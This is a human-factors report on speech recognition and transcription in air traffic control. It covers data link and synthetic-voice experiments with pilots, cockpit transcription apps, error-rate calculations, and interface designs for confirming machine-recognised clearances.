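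This result matters more for data link, whose designers can leave out the voice, than for transcripts, where the controller speaks and the interruption comes with or without the text. Adding text to voice, which is the relevant comparison for transcripts, cut readback errors from 10% to 4%. It also seemed to help pilots hold their heading and speed, though those differences could be due to chance.

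The eye-tracking results are more worrying because pilots who had just heard an instruction still spent about as much time looking at the text as they did when there was no voice, rather than checking only the items they had forgotten. Helleberg and Wickens suggest that the pilots did not want to rely on memory and consulted the display every time. The pilots' error rate was also close to the rate for text alone, which is consistent with reading back from the screen.

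The experiment does not establish that pilots would treat a transcript the same way and so make it their main source for the clearance. Some of them may have been comparing the text with what they had heard, which an eye tracker cannot distinguish from simply reading it. The pilots also had good reason to trust the text, since it was the clearance itself rather than a transcript of it.

### Messages read aloud by a synthetic voice

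The FAA funded two experiments to find out whether pilots would spend less time looking down if a synthetic voice read data link messages aloud. Lennertz, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues (2012), in *NextGen Flight Deck Data Comm*, tested 32 pilots from an aviation university, who flew alone in a Cessna 172 training simulator and read the messages on a tablet strapped to one leg. Lennertz, Sparko and colleagues (2015), in a follow-up with the same title, tested 16 two-pilot crews in a Boeing 737 simulator. The crews flew for about an hour from New York towards Cleveland and read the messages on a screen they also used for the flight computer. In both experiments, pilots flew once with text only and once with text and voice.

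The Cessna pilots looked at the tablet for an average of 147 seconds with text only and 127 seconds with text and voice. This 20-second reduction over a half-hour flight is statistically significant but small. The pilots mistakenly answered calls to aircraft with similar callsigns seven times in each condition, so the voice did not make this error more likely.

One message to the Cessna pilots was an instruction to climb to 3,000 feet when they reached a radio beacon called Ormond. With text only, three pilots climbed at once and four failed to climb at the beacon. With the voice, one pilot climbed at once and one failed to climb at the beacon. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 6%), but the seven errors with text only show that pilots can still act wrongly on a correct text.

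Only 12% of the time pilots spent looking at the tablet fell within ten seconds of a message arriving. They must have spent some of the rest answering messages, but they could also reread past messages in a log. Rereading is an advantage with data link, because the message stays correct. But a pilot who rereads a transcript two minutes later is comparing the text with a much weaker memory of the voice, or with none.

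In the Boeing 737, both pilots looked down at the screen at the same time more often with the voice, but each of these shared looks was about 0.9 seconds shorter. Both pilots were looking at the screen together for 7% of the flight with or without the voice. Lennertz and colleagues write in their summary that the voice led to less time looking down, but this is true only of the length of each look.

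The voice did not reduce how often crews went back to earlier pages of a message, and they printed about five of the 20 messages in both conditions. Some were used to printing messages at their own airlines. Twelve of the 16 crews acknowledged messages faster with text only, perhaps because the others in the cockpit had nothing to wait for once they had read the message.

Earlier experiments produced conflicting results on whether speech helps pilots. In *Investigating Pilot Performance Using Mixed-Modality Simulated Data Link*, Lancaster and Casali first compared two speech synthesisers in cockpit noise, then tested 16 pilots with the more intelligible one. Pilots rated their workload as "high" or "dangerous" more often with text alone than with speech alone or both together, and they also spent the most time head-down with text alone. Helleberg and Wickens had found nearly the opposite.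 Lennertz and colleagues suggest that better synthetic speech may explain the difference.

Lennertz and colleagues cite two more experiments in their review, which also gave mixed results. Lu and colleagues found in 2012 that airline pilots took 5.6 seconds to respond to messages with text and voice and 9.9 seconds with text alone, with no difference in accuracy. McCarley and colleagues found in 2010 that pilots looked outside the longest with voice alone but held their altitude worst. The experiments differed too much in their simulators, tasks and voices to show that any format is best overall.

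### When the voice cancelled the text

Both FAA experiments included a clearance whose spoken and written versions disagreed. Data link messages can arrive late, so a controller may change a clearance by radio before the pilot has seen the written version. Lennertz and colleagues wanted to know whether pilots would then follow the radio instruction or the late message, and whether they would be less likely to ignore the late message if a synthetic voice read it aloud.

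In the Cessna experiment, a controller's recorded voice told the pilot to maintain 3,000 feet and disregard a data link message to descend to 2,000. The message arrived 30 seconds later. The pilot was supposed to acknowledge the controller by radio and then answer UNABLE to the message. Half the pilots faced this situation with text only, and half with text and voice.

| Response | Text only, 16 pilots | Text and voice, 16 pilots |
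|---|---|---|
| Both answers correct | 12 | 10 |
| No radio acknowledgement, message answered correctly | 1 | 3 |
| Radio acknowledgement given, message answered wrongly | 2 | 2 |
| No radio acknowledgement, message answered wrongly | 1 | 1 |

Ten of the 32 pilots made an error, and six (19% of all pilots) answered the cancelled message incorrectly. With the synthetic voice, the wrong answers included WILCO and AFFIRMATIVE, which meant that the pilot accepted a descent the controller had just ruled out. Three of the six had text only and three had text and voice, so the synthetic voice made no difference to this error. Four pilots called the controller to clarify, and one of them asked whether to keep following the data link at all.

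The airline crews did better. A controller told them to disregard a message to descend to flight level 240, and to descend to flight level 250 instead. Only one of the 16 crews answered the message wrongly. That crew had both text and voice, and its error is understandable because the voice that cancelled the clearance was not that of the controller who had been answering its questions. A second pilot and the lighter workload of cruising flight probably helped the crews, but the numbers are so small that chance could also explain the difference between the two experiments.

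These tests were easier than spotting a transcription error in one important way, because the controller had told pilots that a wrong message was coming and what it would contain. Nobody warns a pilot that the software is about to write 2,000 instead of 3,000. If about a fifth of pilots flying alone can answer a message wrongly half a minute after an explicit warning, it would be unwise to assume that they will notice an unannounced error.

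In another way, the tests were harder. A data link message is normally a valid clearance that pilots have to answer, so those who accepted the late one may have thought the controller had changed the clearance again. A transcript does not have that authority, and pilots who knew it was only an aid might find it easier to disregard. The 19% could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of how many pilots would follow a wrong transcript.

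Lennertz and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Logsdon in which pilots received written clearances that were wrong from the start, such as a "climb" to a level below their current one. The pilots accepted these clearances more often when they could load them into the flight computer automatically than when they had to enter them by hand. Typing a value apparently made them think about it. The Hungarian tower controllers similarly felt that entering clearances by hand let them check themselves.

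The errors in Logsdon's experiment made no sense for the aircraft's position, so a pilot could detect them without hearing the clearance. Transcription errors are harder to catch because they usually produce a plausible clearance. A button that loaded the transcript into the flight computer would probably make them even harder to catch.

### Two pilots reading the same wrong text

According to Lennertz and colleagues, ICAO's guidance on data link recommends that both pilots read a digital clearance silently and individually, then agree on what to do before they act. This helps avoid mistakes because the two readings are independent. If one pilot read the message aloud first, the other might hear "two four zero" and then see that number in the text because they expected it.

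Lennertz and colleagues asked the Boeing 737 crews to follow this procedure when they had text only. Most of the pilots agreed that it was necessary, and most reported using it often or always. Among those who did not always use it, seven said they had read the message aloud, four of them without meaning to, and three had been busy or distracted. Four preferred to work out the message together, and one thought this was better teamwork.

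For the flights with a synthetic voice, Lennertz and colleagues recommended a shorter procedure in which both pilots listened to the message but only one had to read it. Thirteen of the 32 pilots did not agree that this was acceptable, and 12 of those 13 flew for major airlines. Some of them said that both pilots should read or verify the message. Their caution seems reasonable, although the synthetic voice and the text could not have differed.

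The full procedure would do little against a transcription error, because it protects against pilots misreading the text. Suppose a controller clears a descending flight to level 240 and the transcript shows 250. Both pilots could follow the procedure perfectly, read the text correctly and agree on 250, and the aircraft would then stop its descent at the wrong level.

The crew would catch the error only if at least one pilot had heard 240, still remembered it and compared it with the screen. Reading the text silently helps a little, because hearing a colleague announce "two five zero" may make a pilot doubt their own memory. But the steps are in the wrong order for a transcript. It would be better for the pilots to agree on what they heard, or set it in the autopilot, before either looked at the text. None of these experiments tested such a procedure, and following it would take discipline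 with the text already on the screen.

Two listeners are also less independent than two readers. If static covers the last digits of the level, neither pilot hears them, and the static may also have caused the transcription error. One pilot may also have been talking to the cabin crew or listening to a weather broadcast when the call came. The crew then has only the transcript to go on, and rereading it will not make it more reliable. The safe course is to ask the controller, but pilots are less likely to feel unsure when the text looks definite.

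## Live transcription for pilots: Airbus and ForeFlight

Pilots in the United States can already buy an iPad app that transcribes radio calls, and a better-known app may soon do the same. On November 17, 2026, Archer Aviation and Jeppesen ForeFlight, whose app private pilots use for charts and flight planning, announced a plan to show controllers' calls as live text. Airbus had already gone further, using software in a test aircraft to draw a controller's taxi instructions on an airport map. Pilots can follow a drawn route more easily than a transcript, but it is harder for them to check the route against what the controller said.

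### Taxi instructions as a line on a map

The Airbus system was part of DragonFly, a set of pilot-assistance technologies that the company's subsidiary Airbus UpNext tested on an A350-1000. In its announcement of the tests, Airbus (2023) described automatic diversion and landing, and taxi assistance, which the team tried at Toulouse-Blagnac airport. The taxi assistance gave crews audio alerts about obstacles, helped them control their speed and guided them to the runway on an airport map. The announcement includes no recognition rates.

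According to the trade publication The Air Current, the aircraft used speech recognition to transcribe the airport information broadcast, a recorded message about weather and runways. It also transcribed controllers' taxi instructions and overlaid them on the airport display. A pilot who doubts a number in the broadcast can wait for the message to repeat, but a controller normally gives a taxi instruction once.

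This could help crews at large airports. Paris Charles de Gaulle has 200 kilometres of runways and taxiways, and the Airbus pilot Pierre Bizet told Aerospace America that with today's complex layouts "you could lose yourself". A crew told to taxi via N8 and L and hold short of L6 has to find those taxiways on a chart and remember the stopping point while steering. With the route drawn on the map, they have much less to find and remember. According to The Air Current, this could reduce runway incursions.

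To draw the line, the software has to pick the taxiway names out of the transcript, find them on the map, join them into a continuous path and add the stop. The pilot sees only the result. If the transcript read "november ate and lima hold short lima six", a pilot reading it would guess that "ate" meant "eight" and might trust the rest a little less. The map would show a clean line along N8, with no sign of the transcription error.

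Omissions are even harder to see. If the software misses "hold short", the line looks like a route that has no stop. This is a realistic failure, since the Frankfurt software missed about one in ten hold-short instructions.

A map can also expose some errors, because the crew may notice a line leading away from the runway faster than they would notice a wrong taxiway in text. But software that completes a route by choosing the nearest connecting taxiway could turn a recognition error into a plausible path. As the crew taxis along that path, the aircraft's symbol stays on the line, which may feel like confirmation but shows only that they are following the drawn route.

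The FAA's *Intelligent Taxi Guidance Platform* (2022) avoids this problem by having the controller send the route to the crew's tablet, where it appears as both text and a drawing. The crew answers with a button such as WILCO or UNABLE. The FAA planned to explore speech recognition as one way for controllers to enter the route, which would let them check their own transcribed words before the crew saw anything.

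Airbus has continued with Optimate, a project that includes a virtual assistant "designed to interpret ATC clearances" (Airbus, 2026). The team tested other parts of Optimate, such as collision prevention, in a truck with a simulated A350 cockpit. The truck logged 250 hours at Charles de Gaulle and two other airports. Company representatives declined to give Aerospace America any results or say how they would measure success. The project is due to end with a fully automated gate-to-gate mission on an A350. If the assistant's interpretation feeds that automation, a recognition error could misdirect the aircraft as well as mislead the crew.

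### What ForeFlight and Archer have announced

ForeFlight Mobile is an electronic flight bag, an app that replaces pilots' paper charts and manuals. According to AIN's *Archer, Jeppesen ForeFlight To Bring ATC Transcription to Mobile Devices* (2026), it will use a speech model called Zee to convert each radio call into text as it arrives and keep a log that pilots can return to. Archer, better known for developing electric air taxis, built Zee and trained it on more than 100,000 hours of radio traffic. The model will run on the iPad itself, so it needs no connection in flight.

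Airbus and ForeFlight have begun the integration, according to *AI Transcriptions Are Coming to ForeFlight Mobile* (Daleo, 2026), published on the day of the announcement. They are still in initial testing, and ForeFlight is measuring how the model performs on recorded radio calls. According to *ForeFlight to Add AI-Powered ATC Transcriptions* (Ryan, 2026), the companies have not disclosed accuracy figures, the price, a release date, which iPads will work or how cockpit audio will reach them. They expect to share more in early 2027.

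The audio connection could substantially affect accuracy. A cable from the aircraft's intercom carries what the pilot hears in the headset, while a tablet's microphone would pick up engine noise. Tests on recordings will predict performance in flight only if the recordings sound like what the iPad will receive. Archer describes Zee as the first foundation model that can run on a device with the accuracy that operations demand, but without an accuracy figure, nobody outside the companies can judge that claim.

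The companies told AIN that pilots need the feature because they make readback errors on more than 25% of transmissions with four or more instructions. The average error rate is roughly one readback in a hundred. This makes a fair case for text, since people tend to forget long clearances, but software is also more likely to make a mistake when transcribing them because they contain more words.

AIN writes that pilots will be able to check a clearance against text "instead of memory", but a pilot who remembers none of the clearance cannot tell whether the text is right.

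Jeppesen ForeFlight has also worked with the FAA on a feature that sends air traffic control clearances to the pilot's iPad or iPhone, where the pilot accepts or rejects them. As with data link, this text is the clearance itself rather than a transcript of one. Pilots who have learned to trust it could easily extend that trust to transcripts in the same app.

Daleo reports in *Oshkosh ATC Provider Plans AI Integration* (2026) that Midwest Air Traffic Control Service also plans to use Zee in its control towers, for both transcripts and "real-time event data". If a pilot's log and a tower's transcript both come from Zee, they could contain the same error, so an investigator should not treat their agreement as strong evidence of what the controller said.

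### An app already on sale

The closest existing product is Stratus Insight, from the avionics company Appareo. In August 2018, Appareo released an earlier app that could replay radio calls and planned to add transcription later, according to General Aviation News' *Appareo launches Stratus app with AHRS and ATC Radio Playback* (2018). AIN's *Appareo Unveils Stratus Insight EFB App* (2020) reports that Appareo then released the full electronic flight bag with both features. A subscription costs $9.99 a month, and pilots need a $49.99 cable to connect the iPad to the aircraft's audio.

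The app shows the text above a playback line, and a pilot can tap a transmission to hear the recording. Reviewers at iPad Pilot News flew with the transcription feature for months and described it in *Appareo introduces new Stratus Insight app with full EFB features*. They found the transcripts helpful and steadily improving but "certainly not flawless", and worse with poor radio quality and some controllers' accents.

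The software also rewrites numbers to make them easier to read. Appareo (2020) gives the example of "one zero ten thousand", which the app shows as 10,000. Controllers sometimes give an altitude twice like this so that a pilot who mishears one version still has the other. If the engine transcribed "one one ten thousand", an app that displays a single number would show either 11,000 or 10,000, and the pilot would not see that the two versions conflicted, as the raw words would have shown.

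The App Store listing for Appareo's *Stratus Insight EFB* says pilots can receive clearances "without needing to write them down". This is the closest the listing comes to an instruction about relying on the text. It gives no accuracy figure and does not advise pilots to confirm doubtful items with the controller. Handwritten notes can also be wrong, but they record what the pilot heard, independently of the software. Pilots who stop taking notes can no longer check the transcript against them.

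### A 12-word clearance at a 15% error rate

This report has no accuracy figures for Zee, but a separate project gives an idea of how American radio traffic affects transcription. In August 2025, Embry-Riddle, an aeronautical university, announced that two of its researchers had reduced the word error rate from about 80% to less than 15% by customising an existing speech recognition tool. They had collected recordings from 12 busy US airports, where general-purpose models performed poorly because of noise, clipped words and jargon. The system is mainly for analysing recordings, but the researchers are also working on real-time uses in aircraft, such as flagging missed calls.

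Suppose a controller says "November two two eight four quebec, turn left heading three four zero", which is 12 words. If each word has the same chance w of being wrong, and errors are independent, then for a call of n words:

Chance of a perfect transcript = (1 − w)ⁿ

At a 15% error rate, the chance that all 12 words are correct is 0.85^12, or about 14%. About six in seven such clearances would contain at least one error. Many errors would be harmless, so the table also shows the chance that the four words that define the turn, "left" and the three digits, are all correct.

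| Word error rate | All 12 words correct | "Left", "three", "four" and "zero" correct |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 14% | 52% |
| 5% | 54% | 81% |
| 1% | 89% | 96% |

(The calculation treats the word error rate as the chance of getting each word wrong, which is only approximately true because the rate also counts added words.)

Real errors tend to cluster, because static, a strong accent or a controller speaking very fast can spoil several words in the same call. In 20 clearances of 12 words each, an error rate of 15% again means 36 wrong words out of 240. If those errors were scattered at random, about three of the clearances would be perfect. If all 36 fell in five noisy calls, 15 would be perfect and the other five would have about seven errors each.

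Clustering therefore makes a transcript more useful than one would expect from the 14%, and some badly transcribed calls will be such obvious nonsense that nobody would rely on them. But the static and accents that cause transcription errors can also make a call harder for the pilot to understand. The transcript would be most accurate when the pilot had understood the call anyway, and those many good transcripts could build trust before the pilot needed help with a call that was transcribed badly.

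Errors also cluster on particular words. In the Vienna trials, the software made errors on "eight" more than twice as often as on the average word. Such errors could garble the callsign N2284Q in call after call.

Digits and callsigns are the worst places for an error, partly because they are hard to predict from the surrounding words. Transcription software can predict "heading" after "turn left", but almost any digit can follow "three". An instruction with a wrong digit also usually looks plausible. An error in the callsign can make a pilot skip a line in the log meant for them, or take another aircraft's clearance as their own. When two callsigns on the frequency are similar, one wrong digit can cause either mistake.

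### Replaying the call or reading it

A pilot who missed part of a clearance can also recover it by replaying the audio. Lightspeed's FlightLink app records and replays radio calls through compatible headsets without transcribing them.

Unlike a transcript, a recording adds no speech recognition errors. If static covers the second digit of a heading, the pilot hears the static and knows the digit is missing, whereas a transcript may show a definite number there. The pilot can still mishear a recording, particularly when expecting a certain number, and a recording can't restore words that never reached the aircraft because two people transmitted at once.

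Replay is slower, though, because it takes as long as the original call, plus the time to find it, and several calls to other aircraft may have come in since. The pilot may also miss a new call while listening. Reading a transcript takes the pilot's eyes off the instruments or the view outside, but it usually takes less time than replay, and the pilot can still hear the radio.

Stratus Insight sensibly pairs transcripts with recorded audio. Appareo describes the text as a visual aid for finding earlier audio clips, much like visual voicemail on a phone. The transcript then only has to be good enough to identify the right call, and a wrong digit does no harm if the pilot takes the heading from the recording. But pilots have to tap the line to hear it, and a pilot in a hurry may well just read the number.

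Appareo advertises replay in its earlier app with the promise that "You'll never have to say 'say again' again". "Say again" is the standard request to repeat a call, and skipping it saves time on a busy frequency. But unlike a transcript or recording, the controller's answer will reflect any change to the clearance, and the controller also learns from the request that the crew missed something. After the readback, when the controller can no longer catch a mistake, a recording is much safer than a transcript.

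### What pilots think

The US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) reported favourably on Appareo's transcription feature in 2020, saying that pilots could receive clearances without writing them down. Its wording is close to the company's own, so the report is better read as product news than as a recommendation based on testing.

Individual pilots were less impressed. On a forum for Mooney owners, aviatoreb (2020) answered the news with "Meh", and another member asked whether it worked. In comments on the iPad Pilot News review, one pilot loved the idea of voice to text for people who fly a lot, while another thought "glitchy voice to text" was no reason to leave ForeFlight. An AvBrief reader with sixty years in computer science wanted AI kept out of life-critical work for another decade, but was responding to ForeFlight's AI plans in general. A handful of comments cannot show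 what most pilots think, and few of these people seem to have tried transcription in flight.

Miller, Holley and colleagues (2025), in *The Technology Continuum on the Commercial Flight Deck*, surveyed 220 pilots, three-quarters of them airline captains and first officers. About 52% trusted AI to assist with pilot tasks, but only 25% would trust it to prevent a mistake without their intervention. The paper's text overstates pilots' enthusiasm because it often counts neutral answers as agreement. For example, it reports that 73% believe AI can make accurate and timely decisions, but only 35% expressed confidence and 39% were neutral.

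The questions were about AI in general, so the answers do not measure trust in transcripts. They suggest that many pilots would accept help with the radio as long as they stayed in charge, since 93% considered it important to stay engaged and be able to override AI. Overriding a transcript means disregarding the text, which a pilot will do only after noticing that it is wrong. Some 83% also wanted specific training on any AI system they used. Training for a transcription app could include noisy calls transcribed with wrong digits, so that pilots see such errors before they meet one in flight.

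## Interface designs compared: keeping the spoken clearance authoritative

Every tool that fills in commands needs a rule for what happens when the operator does nothing. If the tool accepts values by default, an overlooked recognition error stays in the label, but if it discards them, the operator has to confirm hundreds of correct values.

| Design | When a recognised value takes effect | How it looks before then | Where it appears | How the operator undoes it |
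|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna approach | After ten seconds, or sooner with a click | Purple | Radar label, partly on a hidden line | Reject button or another value from the menu |
| Three remote airports | After ten seconds | Dark green icon | Electronic flight strip | Change the icon with the pen |
| Frankfurt apron | At once, if plausible | No waiting state, but the aircraft symbol lights up | Airport map and labels | One click for a handover, a new entry for a route |
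| Braunschweig simulation pilots | Only on confirmation | Filled in, with accept, delete and edit buttons | Flight strip | Delete or edit before accepting |
| Düsseldorf approach, mouse version | Only on confirmation | Yellow | Radar label | Cross or another value from the menu |
| Düsseldorf approach, eye-tracking version | Ten seconds after the controller looks at the label | Yellow, with a coloured frame around the label | Radar label | Another value from the menu |
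| Madrid command list | Never | Listed for reference | Separate window | Nothing to undo |
| Stratus Insight app | Never | Text above a playback line | Pilot's tablet | Nothing to undo |

*Integrating Eye- and Mouse-Tracking with Assistant Based Speech Recognition for Interaction* (Ohneiser, Adamala and Salomea, 2021) compared the two Düsseldorf versions in a small simulation.

Published accounts disagree about whether controllers in Vienna had to confirm the values. Ohneiser writes that they did, by clicking a check mark, but Ahrenhold and colleagues write that the system accepted the values after ten seconds. Automatic acceptance fits the data better, because controllers spent only about 17 seconds per run on mouse entries, too little to confirm every transmission.

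### The cost of confirming every command

In the 24 supported Vienna runs, controllers spoke 6,384 commands that belonged in a label, an average of 266 per run or 7.6 a minute. They used the mouse to change a value 126 times, about five times per run. If each command had needed a click to confirm it, controllers would have made about 50 confirmations for every correction.

The actual number of clicks would be lower, because the accept button in Vienna covered all the new values in a label. At two commands per transmission, a Vienna controller would have to click 133 times per run. At about 1.3 commands per transmission, as in the Düsseldorf study, the number would be about 205.

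If each confirmation takes 1.5 seconds, including the time to find the button, controllers would spend three to five minutes of each 35-minute run confirming values. Entering everything by hand took them almost nine minutes, so compulsory confirmation would use up roughly 40% to 60% of the time the software saved.

Controllers in DLR's earlier trials had already objected to this clicking. Ohneiser and colleagues add that the check mark was in a corner of the label, so controllers had to move the mouse and their eyes to a place that held no useful information.

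A click doesn't prove that anyone has checked the value. At Vienna's command error rate of 2.4%, about 19 in 20 clicks would confirm a correct label, and clicking could easily become a habit. Simulation pilots in Braunschweig left 27% of the software's errors uncorrected even though confirmation was compulsory. Many of those errors were missing commands, which gave the pilots nothing to confirm, so confirmation can at best protect against wrong values.

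### What fits into ten seconds

Automatic acceptance avoids these clicks but gives the controller little time. At Vienna's rate of one command every 7.9 seconds, the gap between transmissions would average about 10 seconds with 1.3 commands in each, and about 16 seconds with two. If calls came at random, then

Chance of another call within ten seconds = 1 − e^(−10/g)

where g is the average gap in seconds. The chance is 62% for the shorter gap and 47% for the longer one. These are rough figures, since a controller normally waits for the readback before calling the next flight, but they suggest that the limit often expires when the controller has already turned to another aircraft.

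There is also hardly any quiet time for checking. The controllers spoke 59,180 words in the supported runs, or about 70 a minute, which would take 23 seconds at three words a second. If the readbacks took as long, about 13 seconds of each minute would be silent, or less than two seconds per command.

A controller who checks a value within the ten seconds will therefore usually do so while talking or listening. The readback looks like the best moment because the controller's attention is still on that flight, but the controller then has to read one number while listening for another. One of the Düsseldorf controllers pointed out that this might be difficult, because the text, the readback or both could contain an error.

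Once the value has turned green, a controller who has been busy and wants to catch up can no longer see which entries are new. A longer limit would help, but it would leave more values waiting on the screen:

Average number of waiting values = commands per second × time limit in seconds

At the Vienna rate, about 1.3 values would be waiting at any moment with a ten-second limit, 2.5 with 20 seconds and 3.8 with 30 seconds. Purple stands out less as more of it appears on the screen.

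A better compromise might be to let the value take effect after ten seconds, so that other programs can use it, but leave a small mark beside it until the controller has looked at or clicked the value. None of the designs in the table works this way. The mark would also help a colleague taking over the flight, who would otherwise see checked and unchecked values in the same colour.

### Confirmation for critical commands only

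The best rule for an ignored value may depend on the type of command. Suppose a controller overlooks 100 values, of which 2.4% are wrong. Accepting them all leaves two or three wrong values in the labels, whereas discarding them all leaves about 100 missing entries. Discarding does less harm overall only if

harm of a wrong value / harm of a missing value > 1 / error rate

At 2.4%, discarding would be justified only if a wrong value were about 42 times as harmful as a missing one. That seems very unlikely for a speed or a route, but it is easier to imagine for a cleared level when another aircraft is just below. The comparison is a little unfair to discarding, because controllers would probably overlook fewer values if they knew that ignoring one deleted it.

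Requiring confirmation only for altitudes, and keeping the ten-second rule for the other fields, would reduce the burden a lot. The Vienna controllers gave 1,978 altitude commands in the supported runs, or 82 per run. At 1.5 seconds each, confirming them separately would take about two minutes per run.

Kleinert and colleagues originally planned something similar for the Frankfurt trial, sorting commands by how dangerous an error would be and by how well the software had recognised them. They dropped the idea after their risk analysis, so the trial never tested it. That analysis covered only the apron and may not apply to approach control, where a wrong level can matter within a minute.

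Selective confirmation can fail because the software decides whether to ask for confirmation based on the command it recognised, which may not be the one the controller gave. If it mistakes an altitude for a speed, it enters the speed without asking, and no confirmation request appears to remind the controller of the missing altitude. Controllers might also come to treat the fields that need no confirmation as safe. How critical a command is also depends on the traffic, since a wrong heading can be harmless in an empty sector but dangerous beside a parallel arrival stream.

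Frankfurt's undo button for handovers is an alternative that takes less effort where an error is easy to see and does no immediate harm, because the controller doesn't have to do anything when the software is right. But the controller has to notice an error without a prompt, so the button would be a poor safeguard for a cleared level.

### Blank fields and plausibility filters

Software can also withhold doubtful values. The Frankfurt software did this with simple rules about which commands can occur together. If it found two different taxi destinations in one transmission, it discarded both, because the speech component lacked the airport knowledge needed to choose between them. If it found a pushback and a taxi destination together, it discarded the destination, which was usually the error.

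Filters can remove most wrong values, as one did in the trial with controllers from Prague and Vienna. But as Kleinert and colleagues note, a filter's rules catch only the kinds of error its developers anticipated. The errors that get through are the plausible ones, which controllers are also least likely to spot at a glance.

A filter can also discard a correct command because it is unusual. During an emergency, a controller may have good reason to send an aircraft somewhere it would never normally go. If the filter discarded that command, the controller would have more typing to do during the emergency. Most of the published accuracy figures come from routine traffic, so they don't show how often this would happen.

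Software can also leave a field blank when its score falls below a threshold. However, Kleinert and colleagues point out that a system could reach an error rate of zero by discarding every command.

One threshold is unlikely to suit all commands. At Frankfurt, the software often missed hold-short instructions but rarely got them wrong, so a lower threshold might have helped. A higher one would make more sense for give-way instructions, which were more prone to error. Developers could set the threshold for each type of command according to how much harm a wrong or missing entry would do.

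Controllers can overlook missing entries too, as they did with the approach clearances on the hidden line in Vienna. The field may also still show the previous clearance. If the software recognises "descend flight level" but not the number, it could grey out the old level to show that it is out of date. This would make many omissions visible, but not those where the software missed the whole instruction.

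### Confidence colours and audio replay

A display can show doubtful values in a different colour instead of hiding them. Speech recognition systems can calculate a confidence score for each command, and the safety assessment for the Vienna and Madrid trials suggested using colour to mark highlighted flights with low scores. The Frankfurt software also produced confidence measures, but the team decided that the display didn't need to distinguish good recognitions from bad ones for controllers. In Vienna, every new value was the same purple, so none of these trials measured whether confidence colours help controllers find errors.

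Whether warning colours would help depends on how many errors they mark. Suppose 24 of 1,000 transcribed values are wrong, and the software marks 100 values as doubtful, including 12 of the errors. A controller who checks only the marked values does a tenth of the checking and finds 12 errors. If that controller used to glance at every value and catch 60% of the errors, or about 14, the colours would make the results slightly worse.

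Colours therefore help most if controllers keep glancing at the unmarked values, which is hard to ensure because the colours are meant to save them that effort. The display should also take account of how far the software had to depart from the words it recognised. If the software has replaced a garbled callsign with the most similar one on the traffic list, a score that measures only how well the final command fits the traffic would still be high.

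Audio replay, which cockpit apps already offer, could let a controller click a level and hear the original clearance, and preferably the readback too. It would settle most doubts about what the controller said, but no trial has measured how many errors it helps people find.

Replaying the recording is probably too slow for a busy controller. A ten-word clearance takes about three seconds to play, which is longer than the average silence per command in the Vienna estimate, so the recording would often overlap with a live call. Replay would be more useful to a planning controller or a colleague taking over the position. The player should also show any later calls to the same flight, in case the controller has changed the instruction.

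### Checking where the controller looks

Eye tracking could in theory give the benefits of confirmation without the clicks. Ohneiser and colleagues tested a system in which an infrared tracker below the radar screen followed the controller's gaze. A recognised value appeared in yellow. If the controller did not look at the label, a frame appeared around it and changed from white to yellow, then light blue, then dark blue, at five-second intervals. If the controller still had not looked after 25 seconds, the system discarded the value.

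When the controller looked at the value, the frame turned green and a ten-second countdown began, during which the controller could correct the value. Other programs, such as conflict alerts, could use the value only after the countdown. This is an advantage over a plain time limit, because a value that nobody has looked at never reaches the tools meant to catch mistakes.

The two participants, a licensed controller and a former trainee, gave about 146 spoken commands per run in the 45 minutes the team analysed, less than half the rate in Vienna. In an average run, the tracker registered a look at all 123 labels with new values, and the later frame colours seldom appeared.

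This shows that the tracking worked, but not that the controllers checked the values. The tracker was accurate to about a centimetre, enough to identify a label but not to tell whether the controller was looking at the speed or the altitude. A controller might also have still been looking at a label just because they had recently spoken to that flight.

Other data from the study make this quite likely. The team ranked flights by how much the controllers had looked or pointed the mouse at them in the last few seconds. In the runs with mouse confirmation, the controller next spoke to the top-ranked flight about 83% of the time. Controllers clearly look at a flight before they call it, and if they are still looking when the value appears, the system counts that as a check. It also counts a mouse resting on the label as a check, even if the controller is looking elsewhere.

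The study could not measure how many errors the controllers caught, because a plausibility filter kept almost all misrecognised commands off the screen. It also used software instead of simulation pilots to pass recognised commands to the simulated aircraft, so the controllers never had to check a label while listening to a readback.

Eye tracking did not reduce workload either. The two participants rated their workload 7 out of 10 with eye tracking and 4 with mouse confirmation. Their average scores on the NASA Task Load Index were 51 and 35 out of 100, respectively. A technical fault delayed the display by about a second in both versions, and two people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the difference is large enough to suggest that eye tracking may increase workload.

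The controllers' comments suggest some reasons. They found it somewhat tiring to hold their gaze on a label. After clicking a check mark, they felt they had finished with a value, but after looking at it they still had to wait for it to turn white. When they gave several commands in quick succession, too many green frames appeared at once, and they couldn't always tell which values the system had already accepted. They wanted fewer colours and no more than three green frames at a time.

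A simpler version might use the eye tracker only to find labels that the controller has clearly not looked at. Ahrenhold and colleagues suggest something similar for Vienna, with a sound or visual cue if the controller has not checked a value within a certain time. This version would interrupt controllers less often. Not looking at a label is also much stronger evidence that the controller has not checked it than looking at it is evidence of a careful check.

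Ohneiser and colleagues also want to use gaze to improve recognition, by making the software favour flights the controller has been looking at. This could reduce callsign errors, though the team has tested only the predictions, not the recognition itself. It could also hide a mistake if a controller looks at one flight but says the callsign of another. The software might enter the command for the first flight, so the label would match what the controller intended even though the second flight's crew flew the clearance.

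### When the voice and the text disagree

One way to prevent the voice and the text from differing is to produce both from the same entry. Ohneiser and colleagues describe TriControl, a DLR prototype in which the controller looks at a flight, swipes down on a touchscreen for "descend" and says only "four thousand". The system combines the three parts into a command and, once the controller confirms it, sends it by data link or reads it out in a synthetic voice.

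The label then always matches the clearance. But if the software wrongly recognises "five thousand" and the controller confirms it, the error becomes the clearance, and a correct readback will repeat it. Confirmation matters much more here than in Vienna, because a recognition error the controller misses goes straight to the crew.

With ordinary radio, the crew hears the controller directly, and the text should not be able to override what they heard. To prevent that, people first need to know which text came from software. The Vienna trial marked this text in purple and the remote tower trial marked it in dark green, each for ten seconds. The Frankfurt team made most results look like manual entries because controllers then needed less training, and highlighted the aircraft symbol to show that a spoken command had caused the change. None of these trials compared a temporary mark with a permanent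 one.

The controller should also judge the readback by ear before looking at the label. Ohneiser and colleagues write that label entries help controllers compare the readback with their instruction. This works when controllers made the entries themselves, but a pre-filled value may be wrong. If the controller clears a flight to level 120, but the software enters 130 and the pilot also mishears it as 130, the incorrect readback will match the label.

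Starting the display's ten-second countdown only when the readback ends could encourage controllers to listen first, because they would still have time to look at the label afterwards. The trials did not include this design. Pilots reading a transcript would also need to listen first, and that is untested too.

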